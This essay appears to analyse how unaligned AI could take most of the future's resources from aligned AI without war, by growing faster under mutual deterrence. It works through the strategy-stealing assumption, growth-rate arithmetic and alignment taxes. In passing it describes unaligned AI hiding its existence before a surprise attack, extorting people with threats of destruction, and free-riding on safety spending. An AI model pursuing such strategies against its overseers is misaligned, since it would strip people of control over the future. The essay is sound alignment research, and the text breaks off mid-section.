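# Losing share without war: how unaligned AI could outgrow aligned AI under mutual deterrence

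## The strategy-stealing assumption and the case for peaceful loss of share

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence act on behalf of human beings. An aligned AI acts on people's behalf and leaves them in control of whatever it gains, whether money, computers, land or political standing. An unaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train a modern AI system on examples and rewards rather than writing its goals line by line, and they have no sure way of checking what goals it has learned. A future economy could therefore contain both kinds of AI. For instance, developers might mostly solve alignment but still produce some unaligned systems by mistake, or a few people might build such systems on purpose.

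Most accounts of how unaligned AI could end badly involve a seizure of power, such as a coup, an engineered plague or an attack on vital infrastructure, but aligned AI could also lose ground peacefully. Suppose that aligned and unaligned AI both hold resources and that neither can safely attack the other. If the unaligned side's holdings grow faster year after year, the aligned side's share of their combined resources shrinks, even while the aligned side grows richer. Share erosion is a fall in share caused by this gap in growth rates rather than by an attack. Whether it would happen depends largely on whether aligned AI can do whatever its rival does, and a well-known assumption in the field is that it can, at least approximately.

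### Christiano's assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go to things people like, on average across possible outcomes. Christiano supports this hope by dividing the human side into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI is, all 100 parties are in the same position, and each should expect 1% of the whole.

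The strategy-stealing assumption lets us infer equal success from equal size. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size can do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence.

Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later what to use it for. Money, computers and energy are flexible in this sense, unlike a finished monument. Christiano includes the word because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips (the stock example of a goal with no regard for people) can plan backwards from that goal. People cannot do this yet, but they can gather resources that would be useful for almost any goal, and for a long time the paperclip AI would mostly be gathering the same ones. In the simplest case, an aligned AI makes exactly the moves an unaligned one would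 make, but holds the resources it gains for people.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games. In a symmetric game where an extra move can never hurt, the second player provably has no guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any move and then follow the same method, and both players would win, which is impossible. This argument doesn't require the first player to spy on the opponent. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano likewise pictures an aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find its strategy, rather than watching the rival and imitating it.

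To argue that the assumption is roughly right, Christiano starts from the claim that the long-run future depends on which outcomes are possible and on how much weight each set of preferences carries in choosing among them. Facts about distant stars mostly determine what is possible. Reaching those stars sooner would make somewhat more resources available, but he expects the difference to be small, because astronomical change is so slow compared with the decades by which present decisions could shift the date. The competition is therefore mainly over weight. Today weight comes in good part from resources, and people with quite different aims can gather resources by the same means.

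He writes that there "isn't a clean argument" for the assumption and treats it as a "plausible default" to reason from while looking for places where it fails. He concludes that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to work with. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and he thinks alignment is the most important. If people can build very capable AI but cannot align it, building it is an excellent way to get whatever the AI happens to want but doesn't help anyone else. The list also includes human fragility, which lets a rival threaten people with a plague, and the possibility that some values are easier to talk people into than others. Other possible causes of failure are recklessness and competing preferences, such as wanting comfort now.

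### Taylor's theorem

Christiano takes the division into equal groups from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which uses it to prove a theorem. The theorem's conditions show what the argument needs.

Taylor considers a game with n players. Each player picks an action and then receives a nonnegative share of a fixed total, with the shares adding up to 1. The shares may also depend on a fact about the world, x, that the players do not know. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares. Players can form coalitions and choose their actions jointly, and these choices can be random.

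For any whole number k greater than 1, a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever the value of x, if it knows the others' policy. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's case, in which 99% of the players can secure 99% of the total.

The proof treats everyone outside the majority as a single minority with m members. The minority follows some policy, meaning a probability for each combination of actions its members might take. The majority splits into k − 1 groups of m players each, and any players left over can do anything. Each group follows the minority's policy but randomizes independently. The minority and these groups are then k teams of the same size playing in the same way, and because the game is symmetric, they all have the same expected share, e. Together the k teams cannot receive more than the whole, so ke ≤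 1. The minority's expected share is therefore at most 1/k, and the majority gets the rest.

This works even if the majority does not know x, because the copied policy is used in the same unknown world as the original. The majority also does not have to be better organised than the minority, because its members only need to act together in groups of m, as the minority's members already do.

But the proof relies on symmetry, meaning that the same policy earns the same amount for any team of that size. It doesn't depend on how good the minority's policy is. Suppose instead that each of the 99 copying groups earns only nine-tenths of what the minority earns by identical play. The majority then gets 89.1 parts out of 90.1, or about 98.9%. A one-off handicap of this size hardly matters, but a handicap in the growth rate matters more because it compounds.

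Taylor's bound can't be improved in general, as a small game shows. Five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays 1, and the players who chose the less popular colour share the proceeds equally. Suppose two players form a coalition and take one colour each. If the other three all choose the same colour, they lose 3 between them. They do best if two choose one colour and the third chooses the other. The two then pay 1 each and the third receives 1.5, for a joint loss of 0.5. Adding 1 to every player's payoff and dividing by 5 turns this into a game with a fixed total of 1, in which the three players get exactly half of the total although they are 60% of the players.

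The theorem gives a 60% coalition exactly half, because 60% lies between one-half (k = 2) and two-thirds (k = 3). Larger versions of the colour game can bring the coalition as close to two-thirds as one likes without raising its take above half. The loss comes from the player left over when the majority divides itself into groups the size of the minority. For a 99% majority facing 1%, the loss is negligible because successive values of (k − 1)/k are so close together in that range.

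A minority gets no comparable protection. Taylor describes a symmetric game in which players name a number from a long list and those who named the most popular one split the total. Any majority can agree on a random number that everyone else has to guess, which leaves the minority with an expected share close to zero. The theorem would therefore no longer apply to an aligned side that started with 99% and fell below half.

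The game also differs from the real world, where an actor's best move depends on its position, what it owns and which laws bind it. The groups therefore have to copy a method for turning their own circumstances into resources, and it is not obvious how they could infer one from a rival's behavior. Christiano's version, in which the aligned AI runs the same kind of search for a strategy, avoids the need to observe the rival by assuming that the aligned AI's search is equally good.

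### A peace that leaves growth free

Christiano adds that, in practice, a large coalition of people would not have to rely on copying the unaligned AI's strategy, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. People with 99% of the world's resources could find the unaligned AI's data centres and switch them off.

A stable deterrence standoff removes that option. Each side can answer an attack with damage the attacker would find unacceptable, so neither attacks. For this to hold, enough of each side's forces must be able to survive a first strike and retaliate, and each side must know this about the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were in roughly this position with nuclear weapons for decades, while their economies grew at different rates.

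The standoff also prevents the unaligned side from winning by force. Without it, an AI with 1% of resources that had kept its existence secret might try to kill everyone in a single surprise attack. If it succeeded, each group's share of resources would no longer matter. Assuming a standoff is therefore favorable to humans, because it rules out this violent catastrophe.

Mutual deterrence discourages each side from attacking the other, but not from building factories, designing better chips or settling empty asteroids. A side that retaliated against this kind of growth would be starting the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

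Taylor's theorem requires the two sides to be playing for a fixed total, which is not strictly the case if either can destroy a large part of everything there is. Christiano describes what might follow. Agents with 1% of the influence threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split, and those with the other 99% cannot copy the threat. He has no strong view on how serious this is, though he can imagine its being "a big deal". But this is extortion, which is a separate way of losing from being outgrown. The case for share erosion does not depend on it, because shares can shift even if both sides keep their weapons purely to deter attack.

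### The argument in steps

The closest earlier statement of the idea is in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay that builds on Christiano's. In its example, an investor with $100 mistakenly gives $50 to a competing firm. If the investor then doubles the remaining money every year while the competitor triples its own, the competitor ends up with nearly all the wealth without taking another dollar from the investor. The essay uses this to explain how humanity could hand over part of its power and later find that it had lost nearly all of it. The argument below places the two parties in a standoff.

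1. Neither side can safely attack the other.
2. Both sides can still grow.
3. Unaligned AI grows faster, for reasons that aligned AI cannot or will not copy.
4. The growth gap (the faster side's growth rate minus the slower side's) lasts long enough to matter.
5. A smaller share of resources means less influence over the long-run future.

If all five hold, people end up with a smaller share of the future than they started with, even without a war.

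The premise that both sides can grow assumes that there is something left to grow into, such as unclaimed energy, unsettled space or undiscovered technology. Otherwise one side could expand only by taking from the other, which deterrence would prevent. The premise also assumes that the unaligned side chooses to grow. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* considers a paperclip-maker that gains 10% of all power and spends it on paperclips. That 10% is lost, but the loss doesn't grow. An AI that consumes its resources therefore threatens everyone else's share less than one that reinvests them.

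The argument must separately assume that the faster-growing side's advantage lasts, because many advantages are temporary. A side that discovers a cheaper way to make chips gains share until its rival has the method too, and then the shares stop changing. The slower side loses nearly all of its share only if the faster side keeps gaining new advantages or has one that the slower side never acquires.

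Losing influence relative to a rival may matter even to people who grow richer every year. In Christiano's picture of the long run, the two sides eventually divide a stock of distant resources that neither can do much to enlarge, so what matters is their relative strength when they divide it. Someone who only wants a comfortable life for people now living has less reason to accept that relative strength is what matters than someone who cares what happens to the galaxies.

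Strategy-stealing is a reply to the premise that unaligned AI grows faster. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates it with hedge funds. A fund with a million dollars loses $100,000 to a competitor, splits the remainder into nine funds of $100,000 each, and has each invest as the competitor does. Each should do about as well as the competitor on average, so the original owner keeps 90% of the combined money however fast the competitor's money grows. If such copying works, no growth gap opens, and the remaining premises can all be true without the shares changing. The argument for peaceful loss therefore needs a reason why the aligned side does not copy, and that reason must hold even with capable aligned AI working on the problem.

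### How erosion differs from conquest and from a wasteful race

A side can own more every year and still lose share if the other side grows faster. Unlike in a conquest, nothing is taken from it, and there is no particular day on which the loss happens. The other side never does anything that a deterrent threat could cover, so even a perfectly reliable deterrent gives no protection against this kind of loss.

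People also confuse share erosion with races that burn up resources, and a simple model helps to distinguish them. Two rivals each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns part of what it owns to get there, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what each has burned. A side that burns a while its rival burns b finishes with 1/2 − a + a/(a + b). Its best response to the rival satisfies b/(a + b)² = 1, so by symmetry a = b = 1/4. Each side therefore burns half of what it had, gains half of the new galaxy, and finishes with three-quarters of a galaxy, whereas a truce would have left each with a whole one. The race destroys a quarter of the total resources but leaves the shares equal.

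Both sides in such a race would be better off if they agreed to burn fewer resources, so they have a reason to negotiate. They have little or no such common interest when one side is losing share to the other. The faster-growing side gains from leaving things as they are, and freezing the shares would mean giving up part of what it expects to have. A race can also shift shares while wasting resources, if one side is willing to burn more than the other to arrive first.

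### Why aligned AI might not copy

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI, noticed that people (Dai included) were using "strategy-stealing assumption" for two different claims. The narrow claim, which is the one Christiano had written down, is that a human group can capture as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI of the same size. The stronger claim adds that capturing this influence would lead to an acceptable outcome. Some reasons for not copying an AI's strategy refute the narrow claim, while others undermine only the added claim about the outcome.

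The strategy-stealing assumption is false if the aligned side cannot find or carry out a strategy that would do for it what the rival's strategy does for the rival, because then no analogous strategy exists for a group of its size. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* distinguishes failing to understand a strategy from failing to execute it. A hedge fund may not know what its competitor does because the competitor keeps its methods secret. Or it may know that the competitor has trained a machine-learning model on market data, but have no engineers who could do the same. Enough detail can make up for a lack of skill, since a fund that had the competitor's code and data could run the model without good engineers. Great skill can also make up for missing detail.

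The essay's other example is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go by searching through far more possible continuations than a person could. The example is much weaker once people have capable AI of their own, because their AI can search too. Wei Dai doubted that an AI that answers to people could use everything it finds. An AI that keeps to its users' short-term wishes and lets them correct it may be unable to follow an intricate plan that they cannot understand, while an unaligned AI does not have to explain its plans to anyone. Christiano replied that a user's wish need not be as narrow as "start a car company". Users could ask the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep them in control of it, and an AI given that instruction should do at least as well as one that looks for plans useful for many different long-term goals. Dai still wanted an explanation of how such a system could both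 accept correction and compete over the long term, and thought it unjustified to assume by default that strategy-stealing succeeds until somebody had supplied one. Christiano's reply does show that people can keep control without micromanaging, but it does not show that they can do so without making their AI less competitive.

The aligned side may also be unwilling to use a strategy that is open to it and would succeed, for example because the strategy is cruel or risks a disaster that its people would mind and their rival would not. The narrow claim still holds if read literally, since it concerns what a group *can* do, but a 99% share now no longer implies a 99% share later. Christiano reads the assumption less narrowly. He thinks strong scruples about how to acquire resources probably do violate strategy-stealing "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". In a standoff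 the majority cannot crush anyone, so this exception does not apply, and scruples would have a long time to affect each side's share.

In other cases, both sides are able and willing to take a step, but one has to use more resources to do it. People need breathable air and working ecosystems, and an AI that serves them has to spend resources keeping these intact. Christiano notes that unaligned AI may bear some of this burden too, because machines depend on complex infrastructure of their own. Lukas Finnveden gives another example in the comments on the same post. Small groups have less incentive than large ones to contribute to public goods, such as reducing extinction risk, but they still benefit from the large groups' contributions. An unaligned AI with 1% of resources could leave all the work of protecting the planet to whoever holds the other 99%, and invest the resources it saved.

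A one-sided burden of this kind contradicts the assumption if it uses up the aligned side's resources, because groups of equal size then get unequal influence from the same strategy. Taylor's theorem excludes this asymmetry. But the burden can also harm something people value without slowing them down. Wei Dai raised the possibility that the best way for an AI to gain resources is to run great numbers of computations that suffer. An aligned side that did the same would keep its share, so the narrow claim would hold, but its own people would find what it had done abominable.

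These reasons overlap, and which one applies can depend on what counts as aligned. Suppose a developer tests a new system for months before deploying it, while an unaligned rival deploys its own successor at once. The developer could skip the tests, so this looks like unwillingness, but the delay could also be counted as a disadvantage that only the careful side bears. Yet an untested system may not be aligned, and if it isn't, whatever it gained would not belong to people. On that view, the aligned side never had the option of copying its rival's haste, because the system that then grew quickly might have been a second unaligned AI.

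## How a growth gap changes shares and amounts

The unaligned side might grow slightly faster by skipping tests or ignoring scruples. How much this matters depends on how long the difference lasts and how much room there is to grow.

### The odds formula

Suppose the aligned side starts with resources A and grows at a constant rate g, while the unaligned side starts with U and grows at the higher rate g + d, so that d is the growth gap. With continuous compounding, after t years they hold A × exp(gt) and U × exp((g + d)t). Dividing the first amount by the second gives the odds, and g cancels:

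odds(t) = odds(0) × exp(−d × t)

After a given number of years, the odds are therefore the same whether the two sides grow at 2% and 3% a year or at 50% and 51%. If the gap is zero, the odds don't change. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of the US and British economies. If the US economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times the size.

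If the aligned side starts ahead 99 to 1, the unaligned side catches up when exp(d × t) equals 99, which takes ln(99)/d years, or about 4.6/d. That is about 460 years if the gap is one percentage point a year, and about 46 years if it is ten.

The share falls slowly at first. With a growth gap of one percentage point, the aligned side takes 240 years to slip from 99% to 90% and another 220 to reach 50%. It loses about a hundredth of a percentage point of share in the first year, but a quarter of a point every year near parity. Comparing growth rates would therefore reveal the problem much sooner than watching shares. A roughly tenfold larger head start, 999 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, only postpones parity from 460 years to about 690.

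A real gap would vary from year to year, so the sum of the yearly gaps would replace d × t. A ten-point gap for ten years has the same effect as a one-point gap for a century, and either turns a ratio of 99 to 1 into about 36 to 1. The gap may also depend on who is ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the policy research organization RAND, models two rival blocs with advanced AI and finds that early leads either fade or compound, depending on how strongly success feeds further success. The model leaves out alignment failures. A constant gap is simpler than either of these cases, so it is the natural one to start from.

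Christiano's early Arbital essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* argues that if unsafe AI is much more efficient than safe AI, resources invested unsafely compound faster, and the original human population gradually loses proportional influence. He estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the unsafe side's proportional influence by between 30 and 1,000 every decade. The lower figure assumes ten times average economic growth, and the higher one assumes ten times the usual return on capital. At the corresponding growth gaps of about 34 and 69 percentage points a year, a 99-to-1 advantage for the safe side would shrink to parity in roughly 14 and 7 years.

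### Losses that happen once

Suppose instead that the aligned side loses 10% of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival. The odds fall from 99:1 to about 89:1 and stay there. With a lasting growth gap, the odds keep falling, and even a one-point gap cuts them by a tenth every ten and a half years.

It also matters who gets the lost resources. If the aligned side gives that same 10% to the unaligned side, the odds fall to about 8 to 1, because the unaligned side grows from 1 unit to 10.9. Christiano raised this danger in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, where he was particularly worried that people would give resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, when they could have stayed out of the competition.

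A single delay also causes a one-off loss, but its size depends on how fast the rival is growing. Suppose the aligned side starts with odds of 99 to 1 and stops growing for a year. If its rival doubles every 30 years or so, as in recent history, the odds fall to about 97 to 1. If the rival doubles every year, they fall to about 50 to 1. If it doubles every month, the aligned side ends the year with about 2% of the total. Forethought considers it plausible that an economy near the limits of technology could double in weeks.

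Recurring delays produce a lasting gap in growth rates. If one developer needs 13 months for each generation of machines and its rival needs 12 for an equal improvement, the slower developer's growth rate is about 8% lower for as long as the pattern continues.

Christiano thought that if people cared less than an unaligned AI about the distant future, this might give the AI a "one-time advantage" without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai wasn't sure that it would happen only once, and added that even a single loss could take away much of the universe's potential value. The arithmetic supports Dai's second point only if the loss is very large. If people started with a 99% share, used up 90% of their resources on other things and then competed on equal terms, they would still have a 91% share. A one-off loss would have to take almost 99% of their resources before the AI's share equaled theirs.

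### When lower productivity means slower growth

An aligned side might get less output from the same machines, perhaps because people have to check the work. Whether this is a one-off loss or a lasting growth gap depends on how the economy grows.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economic models in which machines can do essentially all work. Machines can then build more machines, and the stock of them grows at a rate equal to

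saving rate × productivity − depreciation

The saving rate is the fraction of output reinvested. Productivity is roughly how many machines one machine can build in a year, and depreciation is the fraction of machines that wear out in that time. Under constant returns, a thousand machines build a thousand times as many new machines as one does, so the growth rate does not fall as the stock grows.

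In this model, lower productivity directly reduces growth. An unaligned side that reinvests half its output, has a productivity of 0.5 and loses 5% of its machines a year grows at 20%. An aligned side with the same saving and depreciation but 10% lower productivity grows at 17.5%. With that gap of 2.5 percentage points a year, an aligned side that starts with a 99-to-1 lead falls to parity in about 184 years. Its growth rate is 12.5% lower than its rival's, although its productivity is only 10% lower, because both sides' machines wear out at the same rate.

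In an early essay, Christiano judged that society had a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap and a low chance of handling a tenfold gap. The calculation suggests that even the 10% gap could eventually shift most of the resources to unaligned AI, although people would have generations to narrow it.

The result is different in the growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. Each additional machine adds less than the one before, because machines have to work with something that does not multiply alongside them, such as labour or land. Extra saving speeds up growth for a while, but the growth rate then settles at

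rate of technological improvement / (1 − α)

where α is capital's share of output. Neither the saving rate nor the level of productivity appears in this formula. If technology improves from outside, at the same rate for both sides, a side that is always 10% less productive ends up smaller than it would have been but eventually grows as fast as its rival.

How much smaller it ends up depends on α. Once growth has settled, output is proportional to productivity raised to the power 1/(1 − α). With α at about one-third, which Trammell and Korinek use for the present economy, a 10% loss of productivity lowers output by 15% in the long run. They also consider an economy in which machines have replaced labour, and the only input that cannot be multiplied is land, with a 5% share of output. There α is 0.95 and the power is 20, so the same 10% loss eventually lowers output by 88%, and the odds fall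 from 99 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

If technology improves by 1% a year, this economy grows at 20%. With 5% depreciation, the less productive side at first falls behind by about 2.4 percentage points a year, almost as quickly as in the model with constant returns. Half of the eventual loss appears within about 25 years, but the rest takes more than a century. When machines do nearly everything, the Solow model therefore gives the aligned side only a low floor, and for decades the decline looks much like one that never ends.

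The Solow result also depends on both sides getting new technology at the same pace. If each side had to do its own research, the side with lower output would do less, and the gap could last or widen as the leader grew.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI works autonomously and can copy itself. In simulations up to 2045, the autonomous economy grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. If the smaller of two rivals grew faster by these amounts, it would close a 99-to-1 gap in about 120 years at the average and 180 years at the median. However, Sytsma assumes that the autonomous AI is aligned, so the difference measures the growth lost by keeping people in every process rather than the growth lost by aligning AI.

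### Finite room

Some exponential growth rates cannot be sustained for 460 years. At 20% a year, an economy would grow to more than 10^36 times its original size, and there is not enough energy or matter nearby to support that. This limit on growth also limits how far a growth gap can erode a share.

Suppose alignment cuts the growth rate by a fraction f. When the faster side has grown by a factor of R, the slower side has grown by a factor of R to the power (1 − f), so the odds have fallen by a factor of R to the power f. This is true whether the expansion takes thirty years or a thousand, as long as the two growth rates stay in the same proportion.

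The Sun's total output gives a rough value for R. It is about two billion times the energy that reaches Earth, so a civilization that went from using all of Earth's sunlight to using all of the Sun's output would grow by a factor of about two billion, or 31 doublings. If f is 5%, the slower side finishes about one and a half doublings behind, which divides its odds by 2.9. If f is 30%, it finishes more than nine doublings behind, which divides its odds by about 617.

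The table shows the aligned side's final share when it starts with 99%. In the middle column, both sides stop growing when the faster one has grown by a factor of two billion. In the right-hand column, they stop when their combined resources have grown by that factor.

| Cut in the aligned side's growth rate (f) | Share when the faster side has grown two billion times | Share when the combined total has grown two billion times |
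| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 97% | 97% |
| 10% | 92% | 90% |
| 20% | 58% | 37% |
| 30% | 14% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The two columns differ because the unaligned side starts with only 1% of the total. If it can keep expanding until no room is left, it can grow by a factor of up to 200 billion, and the extra doublings widen its lead. This makes little difference when f is small, because the aligned side fills most of the room.

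In both columns, the aligned side keeps nearly everything if f is 5% and loses most of it if f is 30%. It keeps half when f is about 21% in the middle column and about 18% in the right-hand one. Share erosion would therefore be a minor loss if alignment cuts the growth rate by a few percent, but a disaster if the cut is a few tens of percent.

This is why a gap in percentage points can be misleading. Suppose the aligned side grows at 2% a year and its rival at 3%. The aligned side's growth rate is a third lower, and it ends up with about 7% of the total by the time its rival has grown two billion times. At growth rates of 69% and 70%, the gap is still one point, but the rival grows by the same factor in about 31 years, and the aligned side keeps more than 98%. Very fast growth is therefore less dangerous than it looks if alignment lowers the growth rate by a fixed number of points, but it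 offers no protection if alignment lowers the rate by a fixed fraction.

Two billion may also be too low. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Starting from present energy use, the expansion would be about 10 trillion-fold. If the faster side grew by that much, an f of 5% would still leave the aligned side with about 96%, but an f of 30% would leave it with about 1%. The calculation doesn't apply in this form beyond the solar system, where growth must become slower than exponential because no one can travel faster than light. Who gets more of the distant stars then depends on a race for unclaimed resources.

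A limit on technology can even help the slower side recover. Forethought describes a country that holds 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once it reaches the limits of technology, it stops growing and the others catch up. But if it uses its lead to claim the solar system's resources, its temporary advantage becomes permanent. The same reasoning suggests that, for aligned and unaligned AI, an agreed division of territory would matter more in the end than which side developed its territory first. If each side had secure rights to a region, the slower side could eventually reach its region's full output. The losses in the table occur when growth also determines how territory is divided.

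### Growing richer with a smaller share

The argument's last premise is that a smaller share means less influence over the long-run future. People could accept all the arithmetic so far and still doubt that the loss matters much, because a group whose share is shrinking can still be very wealthy.

If the aligned side grows at 2% a year and its rival at 3%, they reach parity after 460 years, when the aligned side has about 9,800 times its starting wealth. Even when f is 30% and the aligned side ends with a 14% share, its wealth has grown more than three-million-fold. People with that much could have excellent medicine, plenty of living space and a restored natural world without being richer than the rival AI.

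The case for peaceful coexistence is strongest if property is secure. People could then keep what they own and use it at whatever pace they liked, and a rival's faster growth elsewhere would take nothing from them. Stable deterrence provides some of this security by protecting existing property from attack. People might reasonably prefer it to a struggle over relative wealth that could kill them all.

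But some things are in fixed supply, and a richer neighbour can bid up their price. In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, if production depends on a fixed input that machines cannot easily replace, the share of income going to that input rises towards 100% as the number of machines grows. An aligned side that owned such inputs, perhaps land or mineral rights, would gain from its rival's growth. If it had to buy them, it could become richer in manufactured goods yet be able to afford less land than before.

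Influence is harder to separate from relative wealth. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* applies the economics of employers and agents to a scenario of Christiano's in which AI systems gradually gain influence. An agent whose employer cannot fully monitor its work can keep some extra benefit for itself, called an agency rent. In this scenario the rents are of ordinary size, and most of the loss comes later, when AIs have used them to build up more total influence than humans have. Humanity may be richer overall, but people also "care about our fraction of influence over the future", so they have still lost something of value compared with a world of aligned AI. The loss is permanent if no one can remove the unaligned systems.

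While free energy and space are plentiful and the total is still growing, a side can be better off with a smaller share of a larger total. Once the final total is fixed, a side's amount is its share multiplied by that total, so a 4% share is 4% of everything anyone will ever have. If that total would be the same whichever side grew faster, whatever the unaligned side gets is something people could otherwise have had.

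### Linear and diminishing value

Ending with 4% instead of 99% is a disaster on some views of value and a modest loss on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, compare such views by scoring possible futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future people could realistically hope for is 1. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5.

On a linear view, value rises in proportion to resources, so a second galaxy of happy lives is worth as much as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies that people could affect at 20 billion. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way, with nothing of value elsewhere, would achieve only one twenty-billionth of the possible value. On this view, a fall from 99% of the final total to 4% loses about 96% of what the aligned side could have achieved, however well its own people live.

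On a diminishing view, each additional parcel of resources adds less value, and value may approach an upper limit. Suppose that value, as a fraction of its maximum, equals share/(share + 1%), so that 1% of the final resources achieves half the maximum. The aligned side would then achieve 99% of the maximum with its original share and about 80% with a 4% share. People who held this view would count that as a loss but would take few risks to prevent it.

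Suppose the aligned side can either accept a peaceful 4% share or take a 10% chance of getting everything, with extinction otherwise. A linear view favours the gamble, since its expected share is 10%. On the diminishing view just described, the peaceful outcome is worth about eight times as much as the gamble. Whether people should be willing to risk breaking a standoff to protect their share therefore depends partly on which view of value is right.

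Linear views imply conclusions that many people find absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a choice between a guaranteed flourishing civilization confined to the solar system and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is far better. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as one motivation for thinking that value has an upper limit.

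An upper limit on value does not necessarily lead to diminishing returns in practice, though. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilizations, then humanity can add only a little to the total. Over such a small range, the value curve is almost a straight line, so the view is linear in practice. Returns diminish noticeably only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for people to get close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think views with this kind of limit have serious problems. For instance, these views can rank one option below another even when it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness.

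Moorhouse and MacAskill do not choose one view, since people may reasonably be unsure which is right. In one example, a person splits belief equally between a linear view and two views with an upper limit. The linear view gives the solar-system civilization a score of 0.0001 and each of the others gives it 0.8, so the average is about 0.53. This makes the modest future look fairly good, but it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that implausible, because it would mean that linear views should have lost almost all their weight in the 1920s, when astronomers discovered that the universe was far larger than they had thought. They suggest that the more plausible methods of comparison give linear views more influence than simple averaging does when all the options are better than extinction.

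If they are right, someone who is unsure about linear value still has a substantial reason to care about shares. But a large share does not guarantee a good result on a linear view, because the resources must also go to something close to their best use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most uses fall far short of it, so an aligned side with a 99% share could waste nearly all of it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against concluding from this that great futures are very unlikely, since people can aim at a small target. Few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. However, the aligned side can direct only its own resources at the target, and it would need the unaligned side's agreement to influence how the rest are used.

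The comparison so far assumes that the unaligned side wastes its share, for example by making paperclips. If it creates suffering instead, a limit on the value of good things is much less reassuring. Some views count goods and bads separately and then add the two. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how demanding these views can be by imagining a civilization spread over 10²² stars. If one solar system of flourishing lives is enough to get halfway to the limit on good, and bad things count symmetrically, then a single star system's worth of bad things is enough to stop the whole future from being mostly great.

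An unaligned side that created suffering would pass that threshold long before it had a majority, and perhaps with the 1% it started with. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there is any meaningful limit to how bad a future can be, so further growth could still make matters worse. If there is a limit to how good a future can be but none to how bad, an unaligned side that grew from 1% to 96% of a fixed total and used its resources in the same way would do 96 times as much harm. On that view, the aligned side's wealth could do almost nothing to make up for it.

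## What alignment costs, and whether the cost slows growth

An unaligned side might grow faster because it avoids the alignment tax, which is the extra expense, delay or lost performance of an aligned AI compared with an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and with the maximum tax, an aligned system is useless. Between these extremes, the effect on shares depends largely on whether the tax is one-time or ongoing.

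### Performance, effort and time

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the burden of alignment into three "taxes" in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). The performance tax is how much worse an aligned model does at some task than an unaligned one. The development tax is the researchers' time, computing and human feedback that alignment takes. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a trained model to one aligned well enough to use. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar division into performance, cost and date.

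Leike proposed measuring the performance tax in computing. If an aligned model needs 25% more computing per task to match the unaligned one, the tax is 25%. A side that needs 25% more computing for all its machine work gets 1/1.25, or 80%, of the output from the same machines. Where machines build more machines, that loss slows growth for as long as the tax lasts.

The development tax may slow growth, depending on whether it rises as the economy grows. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model underneath it. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size. A fixed cost soon becomes negligible as the economy grows, so it amounts to a one-off loss. But Leike also expected developers to spend more on aligning more expensive models. If alignment always takes a tenth of what a side reinvests,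 that side's growth slows as much as if its machines had become 10% less productive.

Delay is hard to classify in advance. OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, it could do similar work in three by reusing data and code. He warned against extrapolating this trend, since more capable models will eventually need new alignment methods, especially once they do work that people struggle to evaluate.

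Leike also described how a tax could compound. Suppose AI systems do the alignment research for the next generation, and this research would cost 1% of the new system's development budget if the AI doing it were untaxed. Even a 1,000% performance tax would raise that cost to only 11%. But the cost keeps growing if each generation carries a much higher tax than the one before. If researchers instead find a method that works at any scale, they pay to discover it only once.

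### Reasoning lost to safety training

Most recent studies measure how training a model to refuse harmful requests affects its reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. The model had 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, then tested it on mathematics and graduate-level science. They also used a classifier to count its harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts.

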